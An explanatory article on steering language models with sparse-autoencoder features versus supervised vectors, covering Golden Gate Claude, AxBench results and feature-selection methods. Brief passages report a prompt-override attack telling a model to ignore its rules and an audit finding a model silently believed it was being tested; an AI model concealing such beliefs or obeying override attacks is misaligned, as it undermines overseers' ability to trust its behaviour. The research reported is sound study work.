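At a strength of 3, a reader would rarely notice any effect. At 6, the word "hair" appears about once in 25 tokens, and at 12 the text contains almost nothing else. Real models are more complicated, because the intermediate layers also respond to the change and "hair" is more likely at some points in a sentence than at others. But a steady increase in strength can produce a sudden change in the text.

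Strong steering can also erase what the text was about. A model can store many concepts because their directions overlap, but this overlap also means that adding one concept can lower the readout for another. In the triangle of baseball, anger and French, if a text has anger at strength 1, adding s times the baseball arrow changes the anger readout to 1 − s/2, which falls to zero at s = 2.

Some concepts can be steered over a wider range of strengths. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports tests of steering toward seven types of question. For five of them, fluency stayed high as the match with the intended type improved, and fell only at larger strengths. The best match scores exceeded 0.9 for four types but reached only about 0.6 or 0.7 for the other three.

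### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of feature steering in May 2024. They had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped the feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

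Anthropic then let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had changed only the model's activations, and it stressed that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it on new examples.

Other experiments by Templeton and colleagues changed how Claude handled code, not just which topics it mentioned. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error, and clamping it to 3 times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for correct code. At −5 times the maximum, Claude predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there. Clamping a feature for addition to 5 times its maximum made Claude treat a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as one that added them, and answer 3.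 These are selected examples, but they're hard to explain if the features merely promote a few words.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". The feature activates most strongly on text about the bridge, but by Anthropic's own scoring, the text at a typical activation is irrelevant to it. This matters a good deal for anyone who uses the feature to detect text about the bridge. It matters less for steering, because the demonstration used very high activations, where the name fits. But the demonstration set the feature to 10 times its maximum, far above its activations on ordinary text, so only the steered output could confirm the name at that level.

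### The Eiffel Tower in an open model

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders could not repeat the demonstration exactly. A researcher later tried to reproduce it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of 32 whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. Adding the feature's direction at a strength of 8 made the model answer "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. At 11, its answer to the same question was repetitive gibberish. But when asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

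The researcher systematically tested many strengths on 50 prompts and had another language model give each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The best strength was roughly half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, or about twice the feature's maximum recorded activation. On another 400 prompts, the average ratings at this strength were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency.

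The combined score was only 0.44. This score is the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, averaged over all answers, and the harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero. If every answer had received the average ratings, the combined score would have been about 1.0. Many answers must therefore have received a zero on at least one rating, for example by mentioning the tower in unreadable text or by answering well without mentioning it. The unsteered model scored 1.67 when instructed to refer to the Eiffel Tower.

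Clamping made the model mention the tower more often than adding at the same strength did, without lowering the other ratings. AxBench had found the opposite with Gemma models, and nobody has established why. Other features in Llama may counteract the concept when it becomes too strong, and clamping may override them. Fluency also improved when the researcher sampled tokens less randomly and penalised tokens that had already appeared. Such a penalty reduces the repetition caused by excessive strength but leaves the strength unchanged, and it would also change the text of an unsteered model.

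Strengths above 20, about four times the feature's maximum, almost always produced gibberish in Llama, whereas Claude's text stayed readable at ten times its feature's maximum. Claude's larger size may be part of the reason, but multiples of a feature's maximum may also not be comparable between the two models. Activation vectors at layer 15 of this Llama have a length of about 15, so adding ten times the feature's maximum would mean adding a vector more than three times as long. Transformers generally rescale the result before each block uses it, so the original content would shrink to about 30% of its usual size, compared with about 90% at the best strength. If the bridge feature's maximum was small relative to Claude's activation vectors, clamping the feature to ten times that maximum was a much milder change.

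### Goodfire's public interface

In September 2024, Goodfire let anyone try feature steering on Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Users could see which features had contributed most to a reply and turn them up or down. Goodfire kept the reconstruction error and limited each feature's activation to its recorded maximum in either the positive or negative direction, a far narrower range than Anthropic had used.

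Goodfire trained its SAE on conversations with chatbots. Adding web text produced a wider variety of interpretable features, but Goodfire's researchers judged these much less suitable for steering. They conjecture that a feature becomes interpretable earlier in training than it becomes useful for interventions. If so, a feature could have a good description before its decoder direction is accurate enough for steering.

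They also found it easier to strengthen a concept than to suppress it. The SAE often had several "echo" features that were active on similar inputs. Turning up one was usually enough to bring out a behavior, but preventing the behavior often required setting several to negative values. This makes sense if the features carry overlapping information, because the others can still supply the concept after a user removes one. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had withdrawn the interface and the programming service behind it.

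### Whether strengths scale and sums combine

All these methods rely on two assumptions: that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions gives both concepts together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both in ordinary language models.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction and four strengths so that each strength steered the model towards a different task, one of which was writing replies with a negative tone. In the second, Hewitt trained two directions, each for a different task. Adding them together steered the model towards a third task unrelated to either.

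This is possible because the layers after the edit are not linear. Three neurons are enough to imitate the second experiment. Let a and b be the strengths of the two directions, each either 0 or 1, and let each neuron promote a different task:

| Edit | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second direction only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both directions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

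A similar construction applies to the first experiment. The function ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3) responds only to strengths s between 1 and 3 along a direction, peaking at 1 when s = 2, and is zero at all higher strengths. A network with thousands of neurons per layer can contain many such responses, and gradient descent can search for directions that exploit them.

Hewitt optimised his directions to produce these effects, whereas an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing ordinary activation vectors. He rejects the objection that this makes his directions artificial and SAE directions more natural. He points out that optimised directions often steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and that the averages of activations used in simple supervised steering are odd objects too. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that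 the definition excludes his counterexamples. He allows that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

The reply is only partly convincing. A direction can steer well without matching a unit that the model uses, so the success of optimised directions doesn't settle whether they are more natural than SAE directions. An SAE's directions also have to help describe billions of ordinary vectors, while Hewitt's don't. But this constraint applies only to activations of ordinary size. Clamping a feature to several times its maximum takes the model outside that range, where the SAE's training doesn't guarantee that the effect will keep growing in the same way.

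Some experiments show directly that steering with real SAE features can go wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strengthening the "AI self-disclaimer" feature reduced disclaimers, though the text was badly damaged, and that subtracting three features together garbled some recipes. The problem was milder in the Eiffel Tower experiment, where steering with eight features for the tower, spread over four layers, was only marginally better than steering with one. Those features may have been redundant, and the search for the best eight strengths was noisy.

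Steering vectors from other methods may not be sums of the matching SAE features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features, using four steering methods and five layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Wrong feature names or gaps in the dictionary could explain some of these misses, and an SAE may handle steering vectors poorly because it was trained on complete activation vectors. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the other methods usually find roughly the same direction as the SAE for a given concept.

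## Label-free features against supervised steering

Shukla's decompositions suggest that an SAE feature and a supervised direction for the same concept usually point in different directions, so researchers have to compare them by the text they produce. Besides steering performance, people who favor SAE features argue that the features need no labelled examples, that one dictionary serves thousands of concepts and separates closely related ones, that a user can inspect a change before making it, and that a dictionary reveals concepts nobody had thought to list. Any of these claims could be true even if features steer worse, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

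### How labelled examples become directions

The simplest supervised direction, DiffMean, is the difference between two averages of activation vectors:

w = (mean of x with the concept) − (mean of x without it)

Computing it means running the labelled texts through the model once, with no training. A linear probe does need training. It learns a direction w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

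is close to 1 for vectors from texts with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. The loss is −log p for an example with the concept and −log(1 − p) for one without it. Researchers can then add w to the activations, as with any other direction.

A probe may detect a concept very well but steer badly, because it learns whatever separates the two sets most reliably. Suppose activation vectors have two entries, and baseball adds 1 to both. The entries also vary from text to text for unrelated reasons, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Given enough examples, DiffMean returns (1, 1), which is what the model adds for baseball. If the unrelated variation is normally distributed and independent between the entries, the best linear classifier divides each entry's shift by its variance, which gives (1, 1/9). This direction is 39 degrees from (1, 1), and adding it hardly changes the second entry,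 which later layers may rely on.

Another approach trains the direction on its effect. The training program adds w to the activation vectors while the model reads an example answer that contains the concept, and it adjusts w to lower

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the steered model gives to token t of the answer, given the tokens before it. The language model's weights stay fixed. The result is a trained steering vector.

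*AxBench* (2025), the benchmark of steering methods, introduced ReFT-r1, which combines this with detection. At each token it computes a = ReLU(w·x), and it steers by adding w multiplied by the average of the k largest values of a in the text. Its loss is L plus a penalty on all the other values of a, which pushes a toward zero on most tokens. The result resembles an SAE feature that uses the same direction for detecting and writing, but it is learned from labelled examples of one concept instead of from reconstructing activations.

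Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on preferences. For each instruction they had an ordinary answer, y, and an answer that works in the concept, y*. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives an answer. Apart from a weight, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(ℓ(y*) − ℓ(y))

where σ is the S-shaped function that the probe also uses. If ℓ(y*) is −2 and ℓ(y) is −1, the steered model still prefers the ordinary answer, and the loss is 1.31. If the two values change places, the loss falls to 0.31. The weight multiplies ℓ(y*) and is larger when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept very unlikely, as it would find programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

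A second part of the loss trains the same vector to suppress the concept. It subtracts any positive component along w from each activation vector, then favors a higher probability for the ordinary answer than for the one expressing the concept. BiPO, an earlier preference method, measured the probabilities of both answers relative to the original model, which keeps the steered model close to its usual behavior. Wu and colleagues dropped that comparison, arguing that steering is supposed to produce unusual text.

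### A benchmark built from feature names

*AxBench* compares these methods with SAE features on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. Each layer has its own list of 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", taken from the automatic descriptions of SAE features on Neuronpedia. For every concept, a language model wrote 72 training answers that contain the concept and 72 that don't.

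The steering test uses ten ordinary instructions per concept, none of them from the training set. The model answers each one at a range of steering strengths. Five of the instructions serve to pick the best strength for that concept and method, and the score comes from the other five. As in the Eiffel Tower experiment, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three. For ratings of 2, 1 and 2 it is

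3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

If any component score is 0, the overall score is 0, so fluent, helpful text that never mentions apple trees and a page of "apple apple apple" both score 0.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model's input | 0.894 |
| LoRA | The weights, through small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
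| DiffMean | Activations, along a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Activations, along a decoder direction | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along the probe's direction | 0.098 |

If every successful answer scored 1.5 and every other answer 0, the averages would correspond to success rates of 11% for the SAE, 16% for DiffMean, 36% for ReFT-r1 and 60% for prompting. The real scores are surely not all 0 or 1.5, but averages this low must include many zeros. Moving from the 2B model to the 9B model barely changed the SAEs' average, from about 0.16 to 0.17, while prompting's rose from 0.71 to 1.07.

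SAE features beat some supervised methods and lost to others. Labels alone don't guarantee a good steering direction, since the probe had the same 144 examples as ReFT-r1 and scored less than a fifth as much. The methods that did best were trained on the text the model would produce, unlike DiffMean, the probe and SAEs. Their training examples also resembled the test, because they were answers to instructions with a concept worked in, whereas an SAE learns its directions from ordinary text.

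The choice of concepts helps the SAEs because every concept comes from a feature, so none is missing from the dictionary. A user's own concept might be missing. But the choice also hurts the SAEs, because a wrong name lowers only their score. If a feature is named "apple trees" but steering with it produces text about gardens, the SAE scores 0 for the concept, while the supervised methods are unaffected because they learn from examples about apple trees. If half of the names were wrong and their features always scored 0, the other half would average 0.33, above DiffMean. About 70% of the names would have to be wrong for the correctly named features to match ReFT-r1.

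*AxBench* includes a partial test of this explanation. A second version of the SAE method ignored the features' names and used the labelled training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. The detection score is the chance that a feature has a higher value on a random text with the concept than on a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Choosing features with labels raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many of the named features were poor detectors of the concepts they were named for. Yet steering did not improve. Picking the best detector selects for the encoder direction, but steering uses the decoder direction. Steering improved considerably when Arad and colleagues re-ran the benchmark with features chosen by their effect on the output.

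The supervised scores have also changed. On the same four sets of concepts, the preference-trained vectors of Wu and colleagues averaged 0.72, while BiPO's averaged only 0.19, roughly the level of the SAE. Vectors trained with the plain loss L, without preferences, averaged 0.65, even though the trained steering vector in the original benchmark had scored close to zero. Wu and colleagues ran 72 trials for each method to find good settings, and they found that varying the steering strength at random made training much more stable. Careful tuning can evidently move a method from the bottom of such a table to near the top, so the original ranking reflects the state of each method in early 2025 as much as its potential.

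Prompting still outperformed every single-vector method on the larger Gemma 2 model and on both Gemma 3 models tested. On Gemma 3 27B, prompting scored 1.55 and the preference-trained vector 1.27, on a smaller set of 100 concepts. The case for steering therefore rests on things prompts do poorly, such as keeping a rule in force when a user tries to override it. Wu and colleagues gave 20 rules about what to avoid to Gemma 3 27B, then had the user tell the model to ignore them. The best prompt scored 0.28 for suppression, compared with 0.73 for a preference-trained vector applied in reverse. Without such an attack, prompting was also better at suppressing concepts. These results don't support SAE features in particular, because the vector that resisted the attack came from labelled examples.

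### What labels cost, and when they are scarce

The most obvious advantage of an SAE is that nobody has to label anything. But the labels in *AxBench* came from a language model, at a cost of no more than $0.00006 per example. For one concept that comes to

144 × $0.00006 = $0.00864

or less than one cent. A set of 500 concepts costs at most $4.32, and one for every feature of a 16,384-feature SAE about $142. Automatic naming is cheaper still. At the $200 per million features that Paulo and colleagues estimated, naming the whole SAE costs about $3. The saving is real in proportion and trivial in amount, and it leaves out the cost of training the SAE, which is free only to people who can download one for their model.

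SAE steering also needs some supervision in these tests, because a judge has to rate answers at several strengths before a feature can be used well. With ten strengths and five instructions, that is 50 rated answers per concept. Supervised vectors need this step too, so it favors neither method, but it reduces the relative difference in how much supervision they need.

The cost in cents also depends on a language model writing good examples. It can do that for "terms related to apple trees", but for a rare medical condition it may write fluent examples that an expert would reject, and a direction learned from them would repeat the mistakes. Other states don't show in the text at all. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested without saying so, which means nobody could label those transcripts just by reading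 them.

Sometimes few examples are available. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two approaches on a public instruction-following test and had fewer than 30 examples for each foreign language. After setting some aside for tuning and testing, Xie could use at most eight per language to find a direction.

A rough calculation shows why so few examples could be a problem for DiffMean. Suppose a concept shifts the average activation vector by a distance of 1, and single examples lie a distance of 5 from their average, mostly in directions unrelated to the concept. With n examples with the concept and n without, the error in the difference of averages is 5 × √(2/n). At n = 72 the error is 0.83, and the computed direction has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the true one. At n = 5 the error is 3.2 and the similarity falls to 0.30.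 Five examples could still be enough to pick the right feature from a dictionary, if the dictionary contains it.

SAE features have not improved detection even when labelled examples are scarce, where one would most expect them to help. *Position* describes a study by Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on the original activation vectors of Gemma 2 9B. The features gave no advantage, including when examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, or labels were faulty. This result doesn't automatically carry over to steering, where a direction has to change the text and not just detect a concept in it. A steering test that gave both DiffMean and an SAE five labelled examples per concept would show much more directly whether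 SAEs help when labels are scarce than a benchmark with 144.

### One dictionary for thousands of concepts

A single SAE training run produces many thousands of directions. This was a strong argument for SAEs when each supervised direction needed a hand-made data set, but it is weaker now that the examples for a supervised dictionary of the same size cost $142. Such a dictionary needs no more storage than an SAE's decoder, and the user can add a missing concept later without retraining the others. However, ReFT-r1 and the preference-trained vectors need a separate training run for each concept, so for thousands of concepts the computing time could well cost more than the examples.

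Supervised vectors are not adjusted to one another. Let s be a direction for sport in general, and b and t directions for what is specific to baseball and to tennis, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. If the texts without the concept are a random mixture, DiffMean gives about s + b for baseball and s + t for tennis. These have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so adding one unit of the baseball vector also moves the text halfway towards tennis. An SAE learns all its features together to reconstruct the same vectors, so what each feature represents depends on the others. It may therefore learn s, b and t separately, and a user could then add b to a text about sport without adding any more sport.

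Labels can achieve much the same if the user chooses the comparison well. When the texts without baseball are all about tennis, the difference is

(s + b) − (s + t) = b − t

which drops the general direction but pushes the text away from tennis. With ten other sports in equal numbers, the unwanted part is the average of ten perpendicular directions, and its length is only 1/√10, about 0.32. The user has to know in advance which distinction matters and collect examples for both sides of it. An SAE may already have made the distinction, although splitting and absorption can also put the boundaries where nobody wants them.

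The benchmark scores don't measure whether SAEs give finer control over which concepts appear. The judge checks whether an answer contains the requested concept and doesn't deduct points if related concepts appear too. Steering with an SAE feature that produced text only about baseball would score no higher than steering with a vector that brought in ball games in general. A fair test would request one of two closely related concepts and count how often the other appeared. Without such a test, the finer control that researchers hope to get from SAEs remains plausible but unproven.

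Some evidence suggests that small differences between features matter. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, but only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt. In one group, for a question about the color of a sapphire, three features seemed like they could represent blue, based on the tokens they promote. One of them turned out not to be specific to blue, either in the texts that activated it or in its effects on later parts of the model. The dictionary separated these features, but a user who searched it for "blue" would not have known which to pick.

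### Whether a user can check the change beforehand

A supervised vector is a list of numbers whose meaning comes only from the examples used to compute it. An SAE feature comes with passages that activate it, a list of tokens it promotes and usually a written description. Xie considers this information the main advantage of SAEs over differences of averages, which offer little insight into what they change.

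The supervised direction was the average difference between activation vectors for the same prompts with and without an instruction, such as a request to answer in the JSON data format. To choose SAE features, Xie recorded which were most active at the last token of each prompt and kept those that ranked highly only when the instruction was present. This removed a feature for requests to web services and another for programming concepts, which were both very active with or without the instruction and had no effect when used for steering. Both methods used the same pairs of prompts, so steering with the SAE required just as many labels.

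Xie then removed the instruction and steered with each direction, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

| Direction added | Description of the feature | Answers in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, JSON | None | 97.56% |
| Feature 5340 | JSON | 43.9% |
| Feature 720 | JSON | 25.61% |
| Feature 7211 | JSON | 0% |
| Average difference, lower case | None | 95.56% |
| Feature 16364 | Unrelated to lower case | 92.22% |
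| Feature 5821 | Unrelated to lower case | 91.11% |

For JSON, the difference of averages was easily the best method. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.07%, which also beat every feature. For lower case, all three directions scored about the same, and all did better than asking for lower case in the prompt, which worked 80% of the time. If the test had 90 prompts, as the percentages suggest, the best feature was three answers behind.

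Choosing features by their descriptions would have worked badly. All three JSON features had suitable descriptions, but one of them never worked. The two features that produced lower case had descriptions about things like audio and punctuation. Xie recommends treating such descriptions as supplementary. Every answer that the average difference produced for JSON began with "fastjson", the name of a software library. No description indicated this, but anyone who read a few answers would have noticed.

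SAE features did better in Xie's tests of mathematical reasoning, where they outperformed the average difference at getting the base versions of Gemma 2 to solve problems step by step. Constant steering with a feature tended to make the model repeat one word, so Xie let the strength fall with each generated token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and about 1 by the eighth, so steering pushes the model strongly into a worked solution and then leaves it almost undisturbed. Xie found that the effect resembled adding a guiding word to the prompt. Part of the gain may come from the falling strength rather than the feature. The gain also doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning, because a direction that only made the model begin with the right word could have produced it.

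These results suggest that inspection can rule out some bad candidates and point to good ones, but not much more. Hewitt recommends expecting the network to respond to any intervention in a complex way, and relying on strong evaluations rather than the supposed meaning of a direction. That advice seems right for choosing a steering method, because a readable label saves some trials but users still have to test the steered text.

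### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

The fixed vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream are now an alternative to SAE features for steering, and they need neither labels nor a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for a behavior, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, its automatic description and the words its output vector promotes. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods.

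The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, which need no labels, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers have found similar results for SAE features, but using neurons doesn't require training an SAE.

Neuron vectors may also be less tied to one layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, whereas an SAE normally works only at its own layer. But a search through neurons depends on descriptions, which can mislead in the same ways as descriptions of features. Tigges and colleagues found that some neurons have more than one mode of activity, so a description of the passages may cover several things while the output vector stays fixed.

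If neurons steer this well across more models and concepts, working without labels will no longer be enough to justify using an SAE. Its features would also have to be easier to find or more precise than neurons, which every transformer already has.

### Finding concepts nobody had listed

The advantage of SAEs that holds up best is that they help researchers discover unknown concepts, which has little to do with steering scores. *Position* describes several tasks in which they have done this, although they mostly do worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts.

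One such task starts with news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. The researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent whole headlines, select the features that best predict readership, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of sorting texts by topic, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar study of the human ratings used to train chatbots found a preference for toxic answers, which few people would have thought to look for.

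In another example, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a feature for "rabbit" active before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in that word. This was evidence that the model plans its rhymes in advance, and the researchers confirmed the finding by intervening on the model. *Position* points out that the feature's precision mattered, since a feature for animals in general would not have distinguished planning from a loose association.

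A faulty feature also does less harm in forming hypotheses than in detection or steering. Suppose a feature for questions in headlines misses a third of them. A researcher who uses it to form a hypothesis can describe it as "headlines that contain a question", relabel the headlines by that description and test the hypothesis without the feature. The fault may weaken the initial signal, but it doesn't affect the final test. If the researcher instead uses the feature as a detector or to steer, the fault directly affects the result.

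*Position* accepts that SAEs may still do well on known concepts, and cites Arad and colleagues as an encouraging sign. It also acknowledges the opposing view that the most important problems involve acting on known concepts, which would make success at discovery a poor reason to invest in SAEs. That objection is hard to answer for someone who only wants text about baseball, but weaker for someone investigating an unfamiliar model, who may not know what needs steering.

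Discovery also has practical limits. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to read, because an SAE describes each token separately. Many of the features are "boring", meaning they concern syntax or the particular words that express a decision. Anthropic's researchers have tried averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn before applying an SAE, which gives one list of features per turn instead of one per token. Natural language autoencoders are an alternative method for the same task.

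Finding concepts with an SAE also works well alongside supervised steering. A researcher can find a concept with an SAE, have a language model write 144 examples of it for less than a cent, and train a vector on those examples. *AxBench* did almost exactly this, training its supervised methods on concepts taken from SAE features. Later hybrid methods use the features to build or refine the supervised vector itself.

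## Choosing features by their effect on the output

*AxBench* used labelled examples to pick the features that best detected each concept, but this did not improve steering, because steering depends on a feature's effect on the output. An alternative is to strengthen each candidate feature, see how the model's predictions change, and keep only the features with a useful effect. Several research groups have tried this since 2025. They agree that many features steer badly and that choosing among them matters, but disagree about how to choose.

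### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular tokens. They measure both roles for a feature using the same 20 tokens, those that the logit lens ranks highest for its decoder direction.

For the input score, they take 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each passage where the activation peaks:

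input score = peak tokens that are on the list / all peak tokens

If a feature's list consists of spellings of "primary", and its activation peaks on one of them in 82 of 100 passages, the feature scores 0.82.

The output score needs no passages. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find which of the 20 listed tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

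P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature strengthened − P without it

Without steering, a token such as "hair" is very unlikely to follow "In my experience," so the second term is close to zero and the researchers leave it out. Each feature then needs only one pass through the model. At their average of six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 27 hours.

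The rank hardly affects the output score. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 1% or more, so a token with a probability of 1% ranks 100th or better. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is then at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore almost equal to the highest probability among the listed tokens. The "hair" feature, which steered well, scores 0.81, and the "primary" feature, which never did, scores 0.000005.

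Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few features scored high on both. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both. This fits the results of *AxBench*, where the concept rating kept rising with stronger steering in later layers, but rose and then fell in earlier ones.

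A few features have both roles. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but strengthening it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Features with high input scores tend to promote words that often occur next to their main token, so the researchers suspect that these features are less suitable for steering even when their output scores are also high.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. Strengthening the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school", which the score misses because "school" is not on the list. In early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable, the list may mostly repeat the token that the feature detects, so part of the difference between early and late layers may come from the logit lens. The score also depends on a single prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) leaves open how consistent a feature's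 effects are across contexts, and cites earlier evidence that steering can push some inputs in the wrong direction.

In a first steering test, the researchers let the model continue 50 neutral openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random left the average unchanged. Selecting by output score also helped within the later layers alone, so the score does more than identify late-layer features. But the test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that define the output score.

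### The AxBench re-run

*AxBench* is a harder test because a judge model looks for a named concept rather than a fixed list of tokens. Arad and colleagues repeated its SAE experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concept-feature pairs at each of two layers. They then recomputed the average score after dropping features with low output scores. For the other methods, they used the scores published in *AxBench*.

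| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, re-run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, re-run, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, re-run, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, re-run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published score | 0.602 | 0.580 |
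| Prompting, published score | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a "2–3x" improvement over the published SAE scores, but their own SAEs had already exceeded those scores without any filter. At layer 31, about three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came before they selected any features.

At layer 20, the filtered features reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score. Arad and colleagues report 90.7% of the best method's performance, but that figure is relative to LoRA, which scored lower than ReFT-r1 at this layer. At layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1, but ReFT-r1 did much worse there than at layer 20, and even the unfiltered features almost matched it.

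### The concepts that drop out

Dropping a feature from this average also drops its concept. ReFT-r1 and LoRA had to handle all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered SAE score covers only those whose features passed. Arad and colleagues do not report how many remained, but their averages set an upper limit. No score can be negative, so if a share c of the concepts remained at layer 20 with an average of 0.546, the average over all concepts must be at least 0.546c. That average was 0.293, so

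c ≤ 0.293 / 0.546 = 0.54

At least 46% of the concepts must therefore have dropped out, provided both averages used the same answers. The true figure is probably higher, because this minimum assumes every dropped concept scored zero. If the dropped concepts averaged 0.2, 73% dropped out. At layer 31, the same calculation gives a minimum of 18%.

The concepts that remained may also be easier for every method. A model can work "hair" into most answers by writing the word, but a pattern of punctuation is harder to work in. A fair comparison would use ReFT-r1's scores on only the concepts that passed the filter. The filter is still useful for finding which features in a dictionary are worth trying, but it doesn't help a user who wants a particular concept when the matching feature fails.

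### Differences in how the answers were scored

The re-run also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini, and different instructions. *AxBench* had not released its instructions, so Arad and colleagues drew their own from collections of general, mathematical and programming tasks. *AxBench* uses the steering strength whose outputs the judge rates highest, while they used the one that produced the most listed tokens relative to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model.

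A less visible difference is the order of averaging. *AxBench* computes a score for each answer and then averages the scores, as both Wang and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen describe it. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose two answers receive these ratings:

| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
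|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average rating | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The first answer ignores the instruction and the second ignores the concept, so neither is what the user wanted. *AxBench* would give the pair 0, but averaging each rating across the two answers before taking the harmonic mean gives 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, because the harmonic mean is concave. It would have more than doubled the score in the Eiffel Tower experiment with Llama.

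This could explain much of the gap between the published SAE scores and the unfiltered ones in the re-run. Arad and colleagues suggest other causes: different instructions and an unstable judge. Their comparison of filtered with unfiltered features is more trustworthy than their comparison with ReFT-r1, because they scored both sets of features the same way.

### An independent test on a smaller model

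In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the output score with the original *AxBench* code on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They generated one set of answers for 500 concepts, applied each filter to the same answers, and plotted the average score against the share of concepts kept. The plot shows what share of concepts each filter drops for any gain in the average score.

Filtering features by output score gave an area under the curve about 6% below that of using no filter. Liu and colleagues do not regard this as a refutation, because the model, judge, instructions and choice of strength all differed from the earlier experiment. When they chose strengths by Arad and colleagues' rule, the average fell from 0.140 to 0.105. They suspect this rule suits the larger model better, since the small one mostly repeated tokens at the higher strengths.

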